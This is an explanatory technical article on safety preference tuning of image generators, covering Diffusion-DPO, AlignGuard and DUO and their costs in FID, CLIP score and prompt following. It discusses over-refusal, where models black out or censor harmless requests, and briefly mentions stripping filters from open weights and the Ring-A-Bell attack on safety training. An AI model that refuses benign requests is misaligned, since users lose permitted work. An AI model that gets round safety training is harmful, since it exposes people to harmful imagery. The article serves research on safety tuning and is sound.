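# What safety preference tuning costs image generators in image quality and prompt following

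## Safety preference tuning and what counts as a cost

Safety preference tuning is a way to make an image generator less likely to produce violent, sexual or otherwise harmful pictures. Developers take a finished text-to-image model, show it pairs of images, one safe and one unsafe, and train it to favour the safe one. The technique comes from language models, which developers train on pairs of better and worse answers. Because the same network produces both harmful and harmless pictures, the training can also change harmless ones, such as a picture of a bowl of fruit. Researchers disagree about how much these pictures change, partly because they measure the change in different ways and against different starting points.

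### From noise to an image

Most of the research uses Stable Diffusion, a family of openly released diffusion models. A diffusion model is a neural network that removes noise from images. To train one, developers take a captioned image $x_0$, pick a noise level $t$ at random and mix in random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\alpha_t$ shrinks as $t$ grows, so almost nothing of the picture remains at high $t$. The network receives the noisy image $x_t$ and the caption $c$ and predicts the noise. Its denoising error is the squared distance between the true noise $\epsilon$ and the prediction, $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c)\|^2$, and training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make that error small across a very large collection of images.

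To generate an image, the program works in reverse, starting from pure noise. It uses the network to estimate the noise, removes part of it, and repeats these steps until a clean picture remains. Stable Diffusion saves computation by working on a compressed version of the image in what is called latent space, as Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*.

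A separate network, the text encoder, turns the prompt into a list of vectors. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the encoder is part of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The denoising network uses these vectors at each layer, through a mechanism called cross-attention, to guide the image it is generating. *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark for safety-tuned image models, lists editing the text vectors, modulating the attention and updating the weights as ways to make a model safer. Safety preference tuning updates the weights of the denoising network. Several rival methods retrain only the text encoder, and *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) mainly examines those. Its findings are a useful comparison, but they do not measure the effects of safety preference tuning itself.

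### Fine-tuning on safety pairs

Fine-tuning means training a finished model, called the base model, a little further on a small, chosen set of examples. Many developers leave the base model's weights unchanged and train small added matrices instead, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA) that takes little compute. In *AlignGuard*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained one LoRA for each of seven categories of harm, then merged the seven into one. Each took about two hours to train on a single graphics card for Stable Diffusion 1.5, or 18 hours for the larger SDXL.

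Preference tuning fine-tunes a model on comparisons between generated images, moving it toward the preferred ones. *SPROUT* (2026) describes it as a standard approach for image generators. The preference is usually a person's judgement of which image is better. The Pick-a-Pic dataset, for instance, supplied more than 851,000 human choices for tuning SDXL. In a safety pair, the safe image is always labelled as preferred, even if it is duller, so the label doesn't indicate which image is more beautiful or accurate.

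To build each pair, Liu and colleagues have a language model write a prompt around a harmful concept such as "homicide", then rewrite it to remove the concept while changing as little else as possible. The image generator draws both prompts. They made 23,690 pairs from 723 concepts and used 15,690 for training.

However, Park, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models*, found that swapping unsafe words in a prompt for safe ones often changed unrelated parts of the image. They instead start from the unsafe image, add some noise, and denoise it while steering away from a word such as "naked" and, where possible, toward one such as "dressed". This removes the nudity but keeps the coarse layout.

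Pairing an unsafe image with a safe one helps limit what the model learns to avoid. Park and colleagues argue that a model trained only to avoid a picture of a naked woman in a forest could lose the ability to generate women and forests along with nudity. A safe partner image with the same woman and trees helps isolate the nudity as the thing to avoid. By the same argument, if the safe image also has a plainer background, the model may learn to prefer plain backgrounds.

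Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the usual way to learn from such pairs. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the base model and adds noise to both images of a pair. The model in training and the frozen copy each predict that noise. Training then pushes the model to reduce its error, relative to the frozen copy's, more on the safe image than on the unsafe one. The objective depends only on the gap between these two improvements, and Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diffusion-SDPO* that a wider gap does not necessarily mean better pictures.

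When the prompt asks for a murder and the preferred image shows two people talking, the model learns to disregard its prompt. To counter this, Liu and colleagues use every pair a second time with a harmless version of the prompt, which the safe image matches.

### Why filters are not enough

Companies that sell image generation already screen prompts against lists of banned words, check them with language models, and run classifiers over the finished pictures. These filters are separate from the generator. That is fine while the company runs everything on its own servers, but Liu and colleagues note that such safeguards "can be deactivated if models are openly released", since anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. The classifiers also sometimes block harmless images by mistake.

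Tuning builds safety into the weights people download, which makes it harder to remove but not permanent. A LoRA that ships as a separate file is as easy to leave out as a filter, so Liu and colleagues recommend merging it into the model's weights before release. Tuning also can't recall a base model that people have already downloaded. They can keep using it, and they have a reason to if the safe version produces noticeably worse images. Yousaf and colleagues similarly note that a large loss of ability could make safe models less attractive than unrestricted ones.

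### What counts as a cost

A benign prompt is a request with no unsafe content, and a safety-tuned model should handle it as its base model does. Given the prompt "three yellow tulips in a blue vase", the tuned model might lose image quality and return three tulips with smeared petals and muddy light. It might also follow the prompt less closely and return a crisp, attractive photograph of two tulips in a red vase. Either failure can occur without the other, so a measure that detects smeared petals may not detect a missing tulip.

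Refusal, or censoring, is a different kind of failure, in which the model treats an acceptable request as unsafe and blanks the picture or removes something from it. This is more likely to happen with a kitchen scene than with a picture of tulips, because a kitchen may contain knives, and the model needs more than the presence of a knife to distinguish a harmless kitchen from a scene where one person threatens another. The hardest cases are prompts near the boundary between safe and unsafe, such as those for medical drawings.

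Safety training aims to make images match unsafe prompts less closely, so that someone who asks for a gory scene might get a calm one. A poor match therefore counts as a cost only when the prompt is safe, which makes the choice of test prompts important. According to Yousaf and colleagues' list of how earlier safety methods tested ordinary ability, the concept-erasure method STEREO used a set of unsafe prompts, on which a low match can be a sign of success.

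Most papers report some combination of the following numbers:

- FID, or Fréchet Inception Distance, is a distance between the feature statistics of generated and real images. Lower is better.
- CLIP score is the similarity that the CLIP model computes between an image and its prompt. Higher is better.
- Inappropriate Probability, or IP, is the share of images made from unsafe prompts that automatic classifiers flag as unsafe. Lower is safer.

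Researchers mostly use FID and CLIP score to measure losses in image quality and prompt following. Yousaf and colleagues list twelve methods, most of them not preference tuning, of which eleven were evaluated with FID and eleven with CLIP score. IP measures the safety benefit. On the test prompts of Liu and colleagues, it fell from 0.51 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 0.07 after tuning. In the same work, harmless captions from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, had an IP of 0.06. The classifiers evidently flag a few pictures whatever the prompt, so IP can't be expected to fall much below 0.07.

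Liu and colleagues also tried training their model to respond to unsafe prompts with something like a chatbot's refusal. The preferred response was a plain black image in one version and the unsafe image with a warning sign over it in another. Both worked less well than using a matched safe picture, with IPs of 0.21 and 0.16. The black-image version also had by far the worst FID on harmless captions among the variants they compared, so training the model to black out unsafe requests seems to have damaged its handling of harmless ones.

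### The alignment tax

Researchers call this kind of loss an *alignment tax*. Wiktionary traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, another researcher in the field. Christiano used it to mean the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and one that is merely competent.

Researchers began measuring the "alignment tax" with language models. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) gave their models a long prompt containing fourteen conversations with a polite and helpful assistant, and tested whether it hurt their other abilities. On Python programming tests, the small models did markedly worse with the prompt, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better. On a test of predicting missing words, models of every size did slightly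 worse. The effect can therefore be a gain or a loss, and Askell and colleagues headed the results "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses".

Around the same time, OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned on human preferences, and found that it did worse than GPT-3 on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) removed much of the loss by mixing the original kind of training text back in. The resulting model beat GPT-3 on one test but still trailed it on translation and two reading tests. The researchers wanted this loss, or "alignment tax", to be small because a large one gives people an incentive to use the unaligned model.

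Jan Leike, a co-author of that work, later distinguished this performance tax from the money and time that alignment takes. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, he says a performance tax exists when an aligned model does worse at some task than an unaligned baseline. One of his examples is image generators. OpenAI launched DALL·E 2 with cautious safeguards that interfered with some legitimate requests, while Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safeguards and attracted more users. Leike adds that the products differed in other ways, so the safeguards may not explain the difference in users.

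The alignment tax of safety preference tuning is how much worse a model performs on benign prompts because of its safety training. This is harder to measure than it looks, since a drop in performance can have other causes.

### Compared with what?

Comparing the tuned model with its base model shows whether users who switch to the safe version get worse pictures. It does not show what caused any difference, because tuning exposes the model to new images and trains it for more steps, as well as teaching it a preference. To isolate the effect of the safety preference, researchers need a control model tuned in the same way on the same kind of images but without that preference.

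The measured effect of safety tuning can depend on which model is used for comparison, as an invented example shows. Suppose judges look at pictures made from a hundred benign prompts and accept 60 of those from the base model. A developer tunes that model on a mixture of safety pairs and ordinary preference pairs, in which people chose the better of two harmless pictures. The judges now accept 66, and the developer announces that safety tuning did no harm and even helped slightly. But when a control model is trained on only the ordinary pairs, the judges accept 72. The ordinary pairs raised the score by 12, and adding the safety pairs lowered it by 6. A user who switches from the base model still gets more acceptable pictures, but the alignment tax is 6 pictures in a hundred, which the comparison with the base model does not show.

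The numbers are made up, but similar gains do occur. *Diffusion-RPO* (2024), a study of general preference tuning with no safety component, included a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained further on Pick-a-Pic images without learning from comparisons. Its scores rose greatly, to about the level of the method under study. The paper attributes this partly to the images having come from stronger generators than the older model. The same plain training made SDXL worse. A study that compared a safety-tuned SDXL only with its base model could therefore make the opposite error and attribute damage from the training images to safety tuning.

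Work on general preference tuning often compares the tuned model with both the original and a plainly fine-tuned control, as *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) does for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Liu and colleagues compare their safety-tuned models with the untuned originals and with other safety methods, but not with a fine-tuned control. They generate both images in each training pair with the model they are about to tune, so it has no stronger generator to copy, and a large hidden gain is less likely than with Pick-a-Pic. When the training images do come from a stronger generator, gains from copying it can hide losses from safety tuning, so an unchanged score against the base model is very weak evidence that safety tuning did no harm.

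## How training on safety pairs can harm harmless images

Training on safety pairs can make harmless images worse in three ways. First, the loss can fall even as the model gets worse at drawing both images in a pair. Second, the safe image does not show what the unsafe prompt asks for, so the model learns to ignore words in the prompt. Third, if the unsafe image also differs from the safe one in harmless ways, the model may learn to avoid those harmless features too.

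The evidence for these three problems is uneven. Researchers have observed both images in a pair getting worse in ordinary preference tuning, but not in the safety tuning of a diffusion model. There is direct evidence from safety pairs that mismatched prompts cause harm. Stray differences plausibly cause damage too, and the main safety methods are designed on that assumption, but their experiments do not isolate the effect.

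### The Diffusion-DPO loss

Diffusion-DPO compares denoising errors on a safe image $x^+$ and an unsafe image $x^-$, given a prompt $c$ and a noise level $t$. Write $\epsilon_\theta$ for the model in training and $\epsilon_{\text{ref}}$ for its frozen copy. For the safe image, what matters is how far the model's denoising error has moved from the copy's:

$$\Delta^+ = \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x^+_t, c)\|^2 - \|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x^+_t, c)\|^2$$

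$\Delta^-$ is the same quantity for the unsafe image. A positive value means the model has become worse than its base model at denoising that image, and a negative value means it has become better. The loss combines the two:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(-\beta\,(\Delta^+ - \Delta^-)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that the developer chooses. Liu and colleagues used 5,000 for AlignGuard. Some versions of the formula include extra factors. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) multiplies $\beta$ by the number of noise levels and by a weight that depends on the noise level. Developers often treat that weight as a constant, and both factors can then be included in the value of $\beta$.

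The formula comes from a simple model of how people choose, and Park and colleagues set out the steps. Suppose every image has a reward $r(x)$, and the chance that someone prefers $x^+$ to $x^-$ is $\sigma(r(x^+) - r(x^-))$. Training should raise the average reward, minus a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for moving away from the base model. The best model on those terms gives each image the probability

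$$p(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x) = \beta \log \frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)} + \beta \log Z$. Put this back into the formula for choices and the two copies of $\beta \log Z$ cancel, leaving only a difference between the two images. A diffusion model cannot compute $p(x)$ exactly, because it would have to add up every possible route from noise to that image. Diffusion-DPO therefore substitutes a bound built from denoising errors, which gives the loss above.

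The loss therefore has no term for how well the model handles the safe image taken alone.

A worked example shows how much this leaves open. Before training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both $\Delta$s are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.693. Now suppose that after some training with $\beta = 5000$ the error has risen by 0.0002 on the safe image and by 0.0010 on the unsafe one. The difference is −0.0008, and multiplying by −5000 gives 4. Since $\sigma(4)$ is about 0.982, the loss has dropped to about 0.018. On paper that is close to perfect, although the model now denoises both images less well than before. Reverse the signs, so that the error falls by 0.0002 on the safe image and by 0.0010 on the unsafe one, and the loss climbs to about 4.02 even though the model has improved on both. (Fu and colleagues define each error with a factor of one half, which makes the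 first result 0.127 instead of 0.018. The direction is the same.)

The loss also does little to repair the damage afterwards. At a loss of 0.018, the pair's effect on the weights is about 4 percent of its initial strength, so the higher error on the safe image stays. *Reg-DPO* (2025), a study of video generation, reports that in practice the loss drops abruptly and the gradients shrink toward zero, while the model drifts away from its frozen copy and eventually collapses.

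### When both images get worse

The safe image in a pair is an ordinary harmless picture. If the model gets worse at denoising it, the model will probably get worse at drawing similar pictures, including for people who never type an unsafe prompt.

Fu and colleagues tracked the errors on preferred and rejected images separately while they tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic. The gap between the two errors widened as intended, but both tended to rise over the 2,000 training steps, with the error on rejected images rising faster. With longer training, two automatic scores of human preference rose at first and then levelled off or declined, and the pictures developed oversaturated colours and texture artifacts.

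The cause lies in how the two images pull on the same weights. Let $G^+$ be the gradient of the error on the preferred image, meaning the direction in which a change to the weights would increase that error fastest, and let $G^-$ be the gradient for the rejected image. Leaving aside a factor that scales both equally, a training step of size $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta(G^+ - \lambda G^-)$, with $\lambda = 1$ in standard Diffusion-DPO. For a small step, the error on the preferred image then changes by about

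$$-\eta\left(\|G^+\|^2 - \lambda\, G^+ \!\cdot G^-\right)$$

The $\|G^+\|^2$ part always lowers the error. The other part raises it whenever $G^+ \cdot G^-$ is positive, meaning that a change that makes the rejected image harder to denoise also makes the preferred one harder to denoise. If $\|G^+\|^2$ is 1 and $G^+ \cdot G^-$ is 2, a standard step raises the error on the preferred image, and reducing $\lambda$ to 0.5 or below prevents this.

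Diffusion-SDPO, the method that Fu and colleagues propose, applies this limit at every step. Computing the full gradients would be expensive, so it uses the errors in the two noise predictions, $g^+$ and $g^-$, which training produces anyway:

$$\lambda_{\text{safe}} = (1-\mu)\,\frac{\|g^+\|^2}{g^+ \!\cdot g^-}$$

The constant $\mu$, between 0 and 1, is a safety margin that makes up for the approximation. The program keeps $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$ between 0 and 1, and sets it to 1 when $g^+ \cdot g^-$ is zero or negative, since training on the rejected image then doesn't harm the preferred one. It multiplies only the rejected image's gradient by $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$. A training step took 184 seconds with the rule, 183 without it, and 314 with the full-gradient version.

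With the rule, the error on preferred images fell early and stayed low. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average ImageReward score, which is learned from human choices between images, was 0.62, up from 0.17 with plain Diffusion-DPO. On the larger SDXL, it rose only from 1.016 to 1.033, and the aesthetic score, which predicts how attractive people find an image, fell from 6.138 to 6.128.

These results support the diagnosis, but two other findings from the same experiments complicate it. Plain Diffusion-DPO still beat the untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on all five automatic scores, so the error on preferred images can rise even as the pictures score better overall. And ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred images, with no rejected images, reached 0.66 on ImageReward, slightly above Diffusion-SDPO. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, Fu and colleagues set $\mu$ to 0.9. If the two prediction errors are nearly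 the same, that setting cuts the rejected image's influence to about a tenth, which brings the method close to ordinary fine-tuning. Even a constant $\lambda$ gave roughly two-thirds of the improvement on two of the scores. On SDXL, though, Diffusion-SDPO improved the model while ordinary fine-tuning made it worse, so the method does more than ordinary fine-tuning.

Fu and colleagues also note that their guarantee holds only for small steps and weakens where the loss surface curves sharply. They did not train on safety pairs. With those pairs, the rule might reduce the gain in safety, because pushing the model away from the unsafe image is part of what makes it safer.

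How serious the fault is on safety pairs depends partly on how similar the two images are. Liu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Concentration from Rollout Errors*, studied video models that learn to prefer a real clip to the model's own reconstruction of it. Their analysis shows that when the two clips are nearly identical, their gradients point in nearly the same direction. If the model also fits the rejected clip less well, that clip has the larger gradient, so raising the model's error on it also raises the error on the preferred clip. In their training run, the error on preferred clips rose well above the frozen copy's in the later stages. It stayed near or below the copy's once they added a penalty that applies only when the model does worse than the copy on the preferred clip. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) proves a similar result for language models, where similarity between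 the model's internal representations of the preferred and rejected answers can lower the preferred answer's probability.

This complicates safety tuning, because developers try to make the two images as alike as possible so that only the harm differs. However, the analysis by Liu, Kong and colleagues applies only if the model also fits the rejected image less well than the preferred one. With an unsafe prompt, the base model probably fits the rejected, unsafe image better, because the prompt describes it. The model is more likely to fit the rejected image less well when developers pair the same two images with a harmless prompt.

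The published results for AlignGuard and for Park and colleagues' method, Direct Unlearning Optimization (DUO), don't include how the error on safe images changed during training, so we can't tell whether it rose. The closest evidence comes from *VCE* (Han, Gong and colleagues, 2025), which tried to erase artistic styles, objects and nudity from LlamaGen, an autoregressive model that builds a picture token by token instead of removing noise. Training on safety pairs with the standard DPO loss collapsed. *VCE* attributes the collapse to summing the loss over all the image's tokens, which makes the gradients erratic, and fixes it by averaging instead. This shows that DPO on safety pairs can be fragile, but the cause is different from a misleading gap, so it doesn't show that Fu and colleagues' explanation applies.

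### Learning to ignore the prompt

In ordinary preference tuning, both images are attempts at the same prompt, but in safety tuning the safe image departs from the unsafe prompt. This teaches the model to ignore some of the prompt's words. Ideally it would ignore only words like "bloody", but a single pair doesn't show which words those are.

Training on safety pairs can make the denoising network stop responding to some differences between prompts, even when the text encoder still represents them all. When developers retrain the text encoder instead, Yousaf and colleagues found that the vectors for different prompts can crowd together.

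When Liu and colleagues reuse each pair with a harmless prompt, they add a second term to AlignGuard's loss. Write $L_{\text{DPO}}(x^+, x^-, c)$ for the Diffusion-DPO loss on a pair with prompt $c$. The training objective is the sum of the loss on the unsafe prompt $c_u$ and the loss on the harmless rewrite $c_s$:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(x^+, x^-, c_u) + L_{\text{DPO}}(x^+, x^-, c_s)$$

Pairing the safe image with $c_u$ trains the model to produce an image that doesn't match its prompt, whereas pairing it with $c_s$ trains the model to follow the prompt.

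Liu and colleagues trained a version without the second term to find out what it contributes. The table below compares this version with the full method and with the black-image and warning-sign versions. All results are for Stable Diffusion 1.5. IP is measured on unsafe prompts, and the other two columns are measured on harmless COCO captions.

| Version | IP (lower is safer) | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score (higher is better) |
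|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no tuning | 0.51 | 69.77 | 33.52 |
| Matched safe image, both terms | 0.07 | 70.96 | 32.32 |
| Matched safe image, no second term | 0.16 | 74.82 | 30.78 |
| Unsafe image with a warning sign | 0.16 | 70.01 | 33.05 |
| Black image | 0.21 | 85.38 | 31.22 |

Dropping the second term made both scores worse. The CLIP score ended 2.74 points below the base model's, compared with 1.20 points when both terms were present, and FID rose by about 5 points instead of about 1. Liu and colleagues' text mistakenly reports lower FID and higher CLIP scores, but their table shows the reverse. Their conclusion that the term protects harmless prompts also holds only if the table is right.

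The second term, meant to protect harmless prompts, also improved safety. The unsafe image is the rejected one in both terms, so removing the second term also removes half of the training against unsafe images. If only the amount of training mattered, the version without the second term should have stayed closer to the base model on harmless captions, but it moved further away. The mismatch between prompt and image is therefore the most likely cause of that shift.

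The warning-sign version and the version without the second term both reached an IP of 0.16, so they are equally safe by this measure. The warning-sign version learned from preferred images that still show what the prompt asks for, with a sign on top. It lost only 0.47 points of CLIP score, while the other version lost 2.74, so it kept far more of its prompt following.

The comparison is imperfect. A picture and its copy with a warning sign differ only in the sign, so these pairs also contain fewer stray differences. Liu and colleagues do not say whether this version kept the second term, and they give no error bars. Still, it is the best direct evidence that any of the three causes applies to safety pairs.

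The black-image version had a much worse FID than the matched-image version without the second term, but a slightly better CLIP score. A black square matches no prompt, so if mismatch were the only problem, the CLIP score should have been worse. A black square also differs from the unsafe image in every pixel and is unlike anything the base model normally generates. The FID may be high because the model learned to make pictures darker or emptier in general, though Liu and colleagues do not investigate this.

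Even with both terms, AlignGuard did not fully return to the base model's scores. The second term covers harmless prompts only as rewrites of unsafe ones, and most image requests, such as a bus in the rain or a plate of noodles, have no unsafe counterpart in the training set. The term also has the same weakness as Diffusion-DPO because it too depends only on a gap.

Han and colleagues report a related failure in LlamaGen, an autoregressive model. This too is a comparison from concept erasure. When they fine-tuned the model directly to answer prompts for an artist's style with safe images, it tended to draw meaningless pictures for such prompts, whatever else they contained. A prompt for a starry night in the style of Van Gogh combines a style to remove with a harmless subject to keep, and the training gave the model no way to separate them.

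### Differences that have nothing to do with harm

If the safe images in the pairs consistently differ in some other way, such as having plainer backgrounds, that difference predicts the preferred image about as well as harmlessness does. The model can then reduce its loss by learning either one.

The safe and unsafe images in AlignGuard's training pairs can differ in more than safety. Liu and colleagues describe the safe prompts as minimal changes to the unsafe ones, but they tell the language model to turn the idea into "a very positive statement" and allow the result to be the opposite of the original sentence. A street brawl can therefore become a street party, with different light, colours and faces. Liu and colleagues also remark that their safe images "typically include visually pleasing effects". A model tuned on such pairs might make harmless pictures prettier and more cheerful,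 which would raise its scores on some measures but would be worse for users who want a gloomy image.

Park and colleagues tried to remove these differences by making each safe image from the unsafe one, using an editing technique called SDEdit. For nudity, they generated the unsafe image from the word "naked", added noise up to three-quarters of the way along the noise schedule, and then denoised it into its safe partner. A nudity detector checked both images, and the program regenerated any pair that failed. They made 256 images this way. In their experiments, the number of pairs mattered little beyond 64.

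Park and colleagues found training on violence less stable than training on nudity. They split violence into blood, suffering, guns and horror, made 64 images for each, trained a separate LoRA on each set and then combined the LoRAs. Their prompts also show why violence is difficult to isolate. The safe counterpart of "a man, bleeding" is "a man, in comfort", and the counterpart of "horror" is "comfort". Removing horror from a picture may mean changing its lighting, setting and mood, since those made it horrific.

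DUO also differs from AlignGuard in that its published loss contains no prompt and Park and colleagues leave the cross-attention layers, where the text enters the network, unchanged. This makes DUO less likely to teach the model to ignore words, but it also prevents the model from tying what it learns to particular words. Any stray difference between the paired images could therefore affect pictures made from any prompt. Park and colleagues acknowledge that removing visual features directly makes it "quite challenging" to preserve the model's other abilities.

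The DUO paper supports its choice of edited pairs over reworded prompts with example images. It does not train one model on each kind of pair and compare the results on harmless prompts, which would settle the matter. Han and colleagues come closer, but only for concept erasure in LlamaGen. They had a language model describe each unsafe image, remove the unsafe element from the description and generate a new image from the rest. After they erased each of three artists' styles, LlamaGen had higher CLIP scores on the styles it was meant to keep than it did after direct fine-tuning. Results for objects were mixed. The new pairs preserved other objects better in two cases out of five, but did clearly worse after erasing "dog", with 64 percent accuracy on the other objects against 78 percent for direct fine-tuning. Their method also changes the loss, so neither result isolates the effect of the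 pairs. Han and colleagues add that DUO's editing suits local changes but not removing a style, which is spread over the whole image.

Editing can also introduce an unintended difference between safe and unsafe images. In DUO, only the safe images have gone through the extra cycle of noise and denoising. *DenseDPO* (2025), a study of video generation, suggests why this might matter. Its pairs came from adding noise to a real video and denoising it. When the amount of noise differed within a pair, the model quickly reached a low DPO loss but its videos did not improve. *DenseDPO*'s explanation is that the model learned to recognise statistical traces of the process instead of quality. Park and colleagues do not test for such a shortcut, so it remains a possibility for DUO.

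What they did find is that careful pairs were not enough to protect harmless images. In preliminary experiments, the pull toward the base model that is built into the DPO loss failed to preserve the model's ordinary abilities. They therefore added a penalty:

$$L_{\text{prior}} = \|\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_T) - \epsilon_\theta(x_T)\|^2$$

Here $x_T$ is pure noise, where every generation starts. The penalty is zero when the tuned model and the base model make the same prediction from $x_T$, and it grows as their predictions diverge. Park and colleagues apply it only at this step because pure noise contains no trace of an unsafe image. At lower noise levels, a penalty could preserve the features that training is supposed to remove.

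Without the penalty, and with a low $\beta$ that lets the model move far from its base, images for harmless COCO captions became unrecognisable. Adding the penalty at the same $\beta$ made them plausible again, and the model blocked attempts to produce nudity about as well as before. Both versions were trained on the same pairs, so extra differences between the images cannot explain why only one collapsed. The collapse looks more like the drift that Fu and colleagues describe, in which nothing in the loss preserves the model's general ability, but Park and colleagues do not report the separate errors that would confirm this. With the penalty and a suitable $\beta$, DUO's FID on harmless captions stayed close to the base model's.

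Training can damage harmless images even when the two images in each pair differ only in their unsafe content. A model that learns to avoid blood may also avoid ketchup because the two look alike. Park and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method and suggest adding pairs that include such look-alikes in future work.

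## Image quality as measured by FID

FID measures how far a collection of generated pictures is from a collection of real photographs. In the two main studies of safety preference tuning, AlignGuard and DUO, most tuned models had nearly the same FID as their base models, which the researchers took as a sign that harmless images had kept their quality. But both studies also found a much larger rise in FID. An unchanged FID is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the score depends heavily on the number of images generated, does not account for the prompts, and can change when a model's style changes without its pictures getting worse.

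### How FID works

To compute FID, researchers generate pictures from thousands of captions and collect a reference set of photographs. A program then resizes every image to 299 by 299 pixels and passes it through Inception v3 (Parmar, Zhang and Zhu, 2021, *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*). Developers trained this network to sort photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The program keeps 2,048 numbers from a late layer of the network rather than the predicted category. These numbers, called features, summarise what the image looks like.

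For each collection, the program calculates the average of every feature and how the features vary together. FID compares the two summaries:

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the lists of average features for the real and generated images. $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ are the covariance matrices of those features, which measure how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. $\text{Tr}$ adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The first part of the formula grows when the typical generated image differs from the typical real one, and the second grows when the generated images vary less, more or in different ways than the real ones.

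With one feature, the formula reduces to $(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Suppose the feature averages 5 in photographs, with a standard deviation of 2. A generator whose pictures average 6 with the same spread has an FID of 1. A generator whose pictures average 5 with a standard deviation of 1 also has an FID of 1, because its pictures are too alike. The same score can therefore mean that the pictures look wrong or that they lack variety.

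### Results for AlignGuard and DUO

Liu and colleagues tuned three versions of Stable Diffusion with AlignGuard and compared each with its base model. They measured FID on images generated from 3,000 COCO captions, using the matching photographs as the reference. The table also gives CLIP scores.

| Model | FID, base | FID, tuned | Change | CLIP score, base | CLIP score, tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
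| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 69.77 | 70.96 | +1.19 | 33.52 | 32.32 | −1.20 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 70.45 | 71.99 | +1.54 | 34.99 | 34.13 | −0.86 |
| SDXL | 68.90 | 75.20 | +6.30 | 35.60 | 34.67 | −0.93 |

SDXL's FID rose about five times as much as Stable Diffusion 1.5's. Liu and colleagues say that AlignGuard works "without impacting generative capabilities on safe prompts", citing the scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5. They call the results for the other two models consistent with it and do not discuss SDXL's rise. They also say that tuning left SDXL's image quality intact, but their evidence for this is sample pictures made from unsafe prompts.

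Greater safety does not explain SDXL's larger rise in FID, because the share of its images flagged as unsafe fell slightly less (from 0.49 to 0.09) than the share for Stable Diffusion 1.5 (from 0.51 to 0.07). A loss of variety may explain part of the rise. Liu and colleagues compared 2,100 pairs of outputs using LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look. The average difference stayed at 0.71 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 but fell from 0.62 to 0.59 for SDXL. The drop is small, and they consider it minimal, but a loss of variety would increase the second part of the FID formula.

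Park and colleagues tested DUO on a much larger set of 30,000 COCO captions. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 separately against nudity and violence. A lower $\beta$ means stronger tuning.

| Version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 | FID | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 13.52 | |
| Tuned against nudity, $\beta$ = 500 | 13.65 | +0.13 |
| Tuned against nudity, $\beta$ = 250 | 13.59 | +0.07 |
| Tuned against violence, $\beta$ = 1000 | 13.37 | −0.15 |
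| Tuned against violence, $\beta$ = 500 | 18.28 | +4.76 |

Tuning against nudity barely changed FID at either strength. With violence, FID was slightly better than the base model's at $\beta$ = 1000 but almost five points worse at $\beta$ = 500. Park and colleagues say DUO preserves ordinary ability about as well as existing methods do. That fits the violence result at 1000, but at 500 DUO had a worse FID than all three concept-erasure methods in the comparison, which scored between 13.53 and 16.87. Park and colleagues also used $\beta$ = 500 to illustrate DUO's defence against Ring-A-Bell, an attack that searches for prompts that get past safety training. They acknowledge that the balance between safety and preservation is more sensitive to $\beta$ for violence than for nudity.

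The CLIP score of 19.88 that Park and colleagues report for DUO at $\beta$ = 500 in the nudity results is probably a misprint. They report 30.95 for the base model and 30.84 at $\beta$ = 250, so the weaker tuning would have lowered the score by 11 points and the stronger tuning by almost nothing. A real score near 20 would probably also come with a much worse FID. When Liu and colleagues used the concept-erasure method ESD to remove 723 concepts at once, the model collapsed, with a CLIP score of 19.01 and an FID of 117.29. DUO's FID at $\beta$ = 500 was 13.65, and Park and colleagues describe its CLIP scores as comparable to those of other methods.

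The results for Stable Diffusion 3, a newer model, are harder to explain, and something other than image quality must be affecting them. The base model's FID was 21.83. Tuning against nudity lowered it to 21.26 at $\beta$ = 500 and to 20.49 at $\beta$ = 250, so the score improved as the tuning got stronger. It is hard to see why removing nudity would improve pictures of buses and kitchens. The untuned Stable Diffusion 3 also scored much worse than the older Stable Diffusion 1.4 under the same procedure, although it follows prompts far better.

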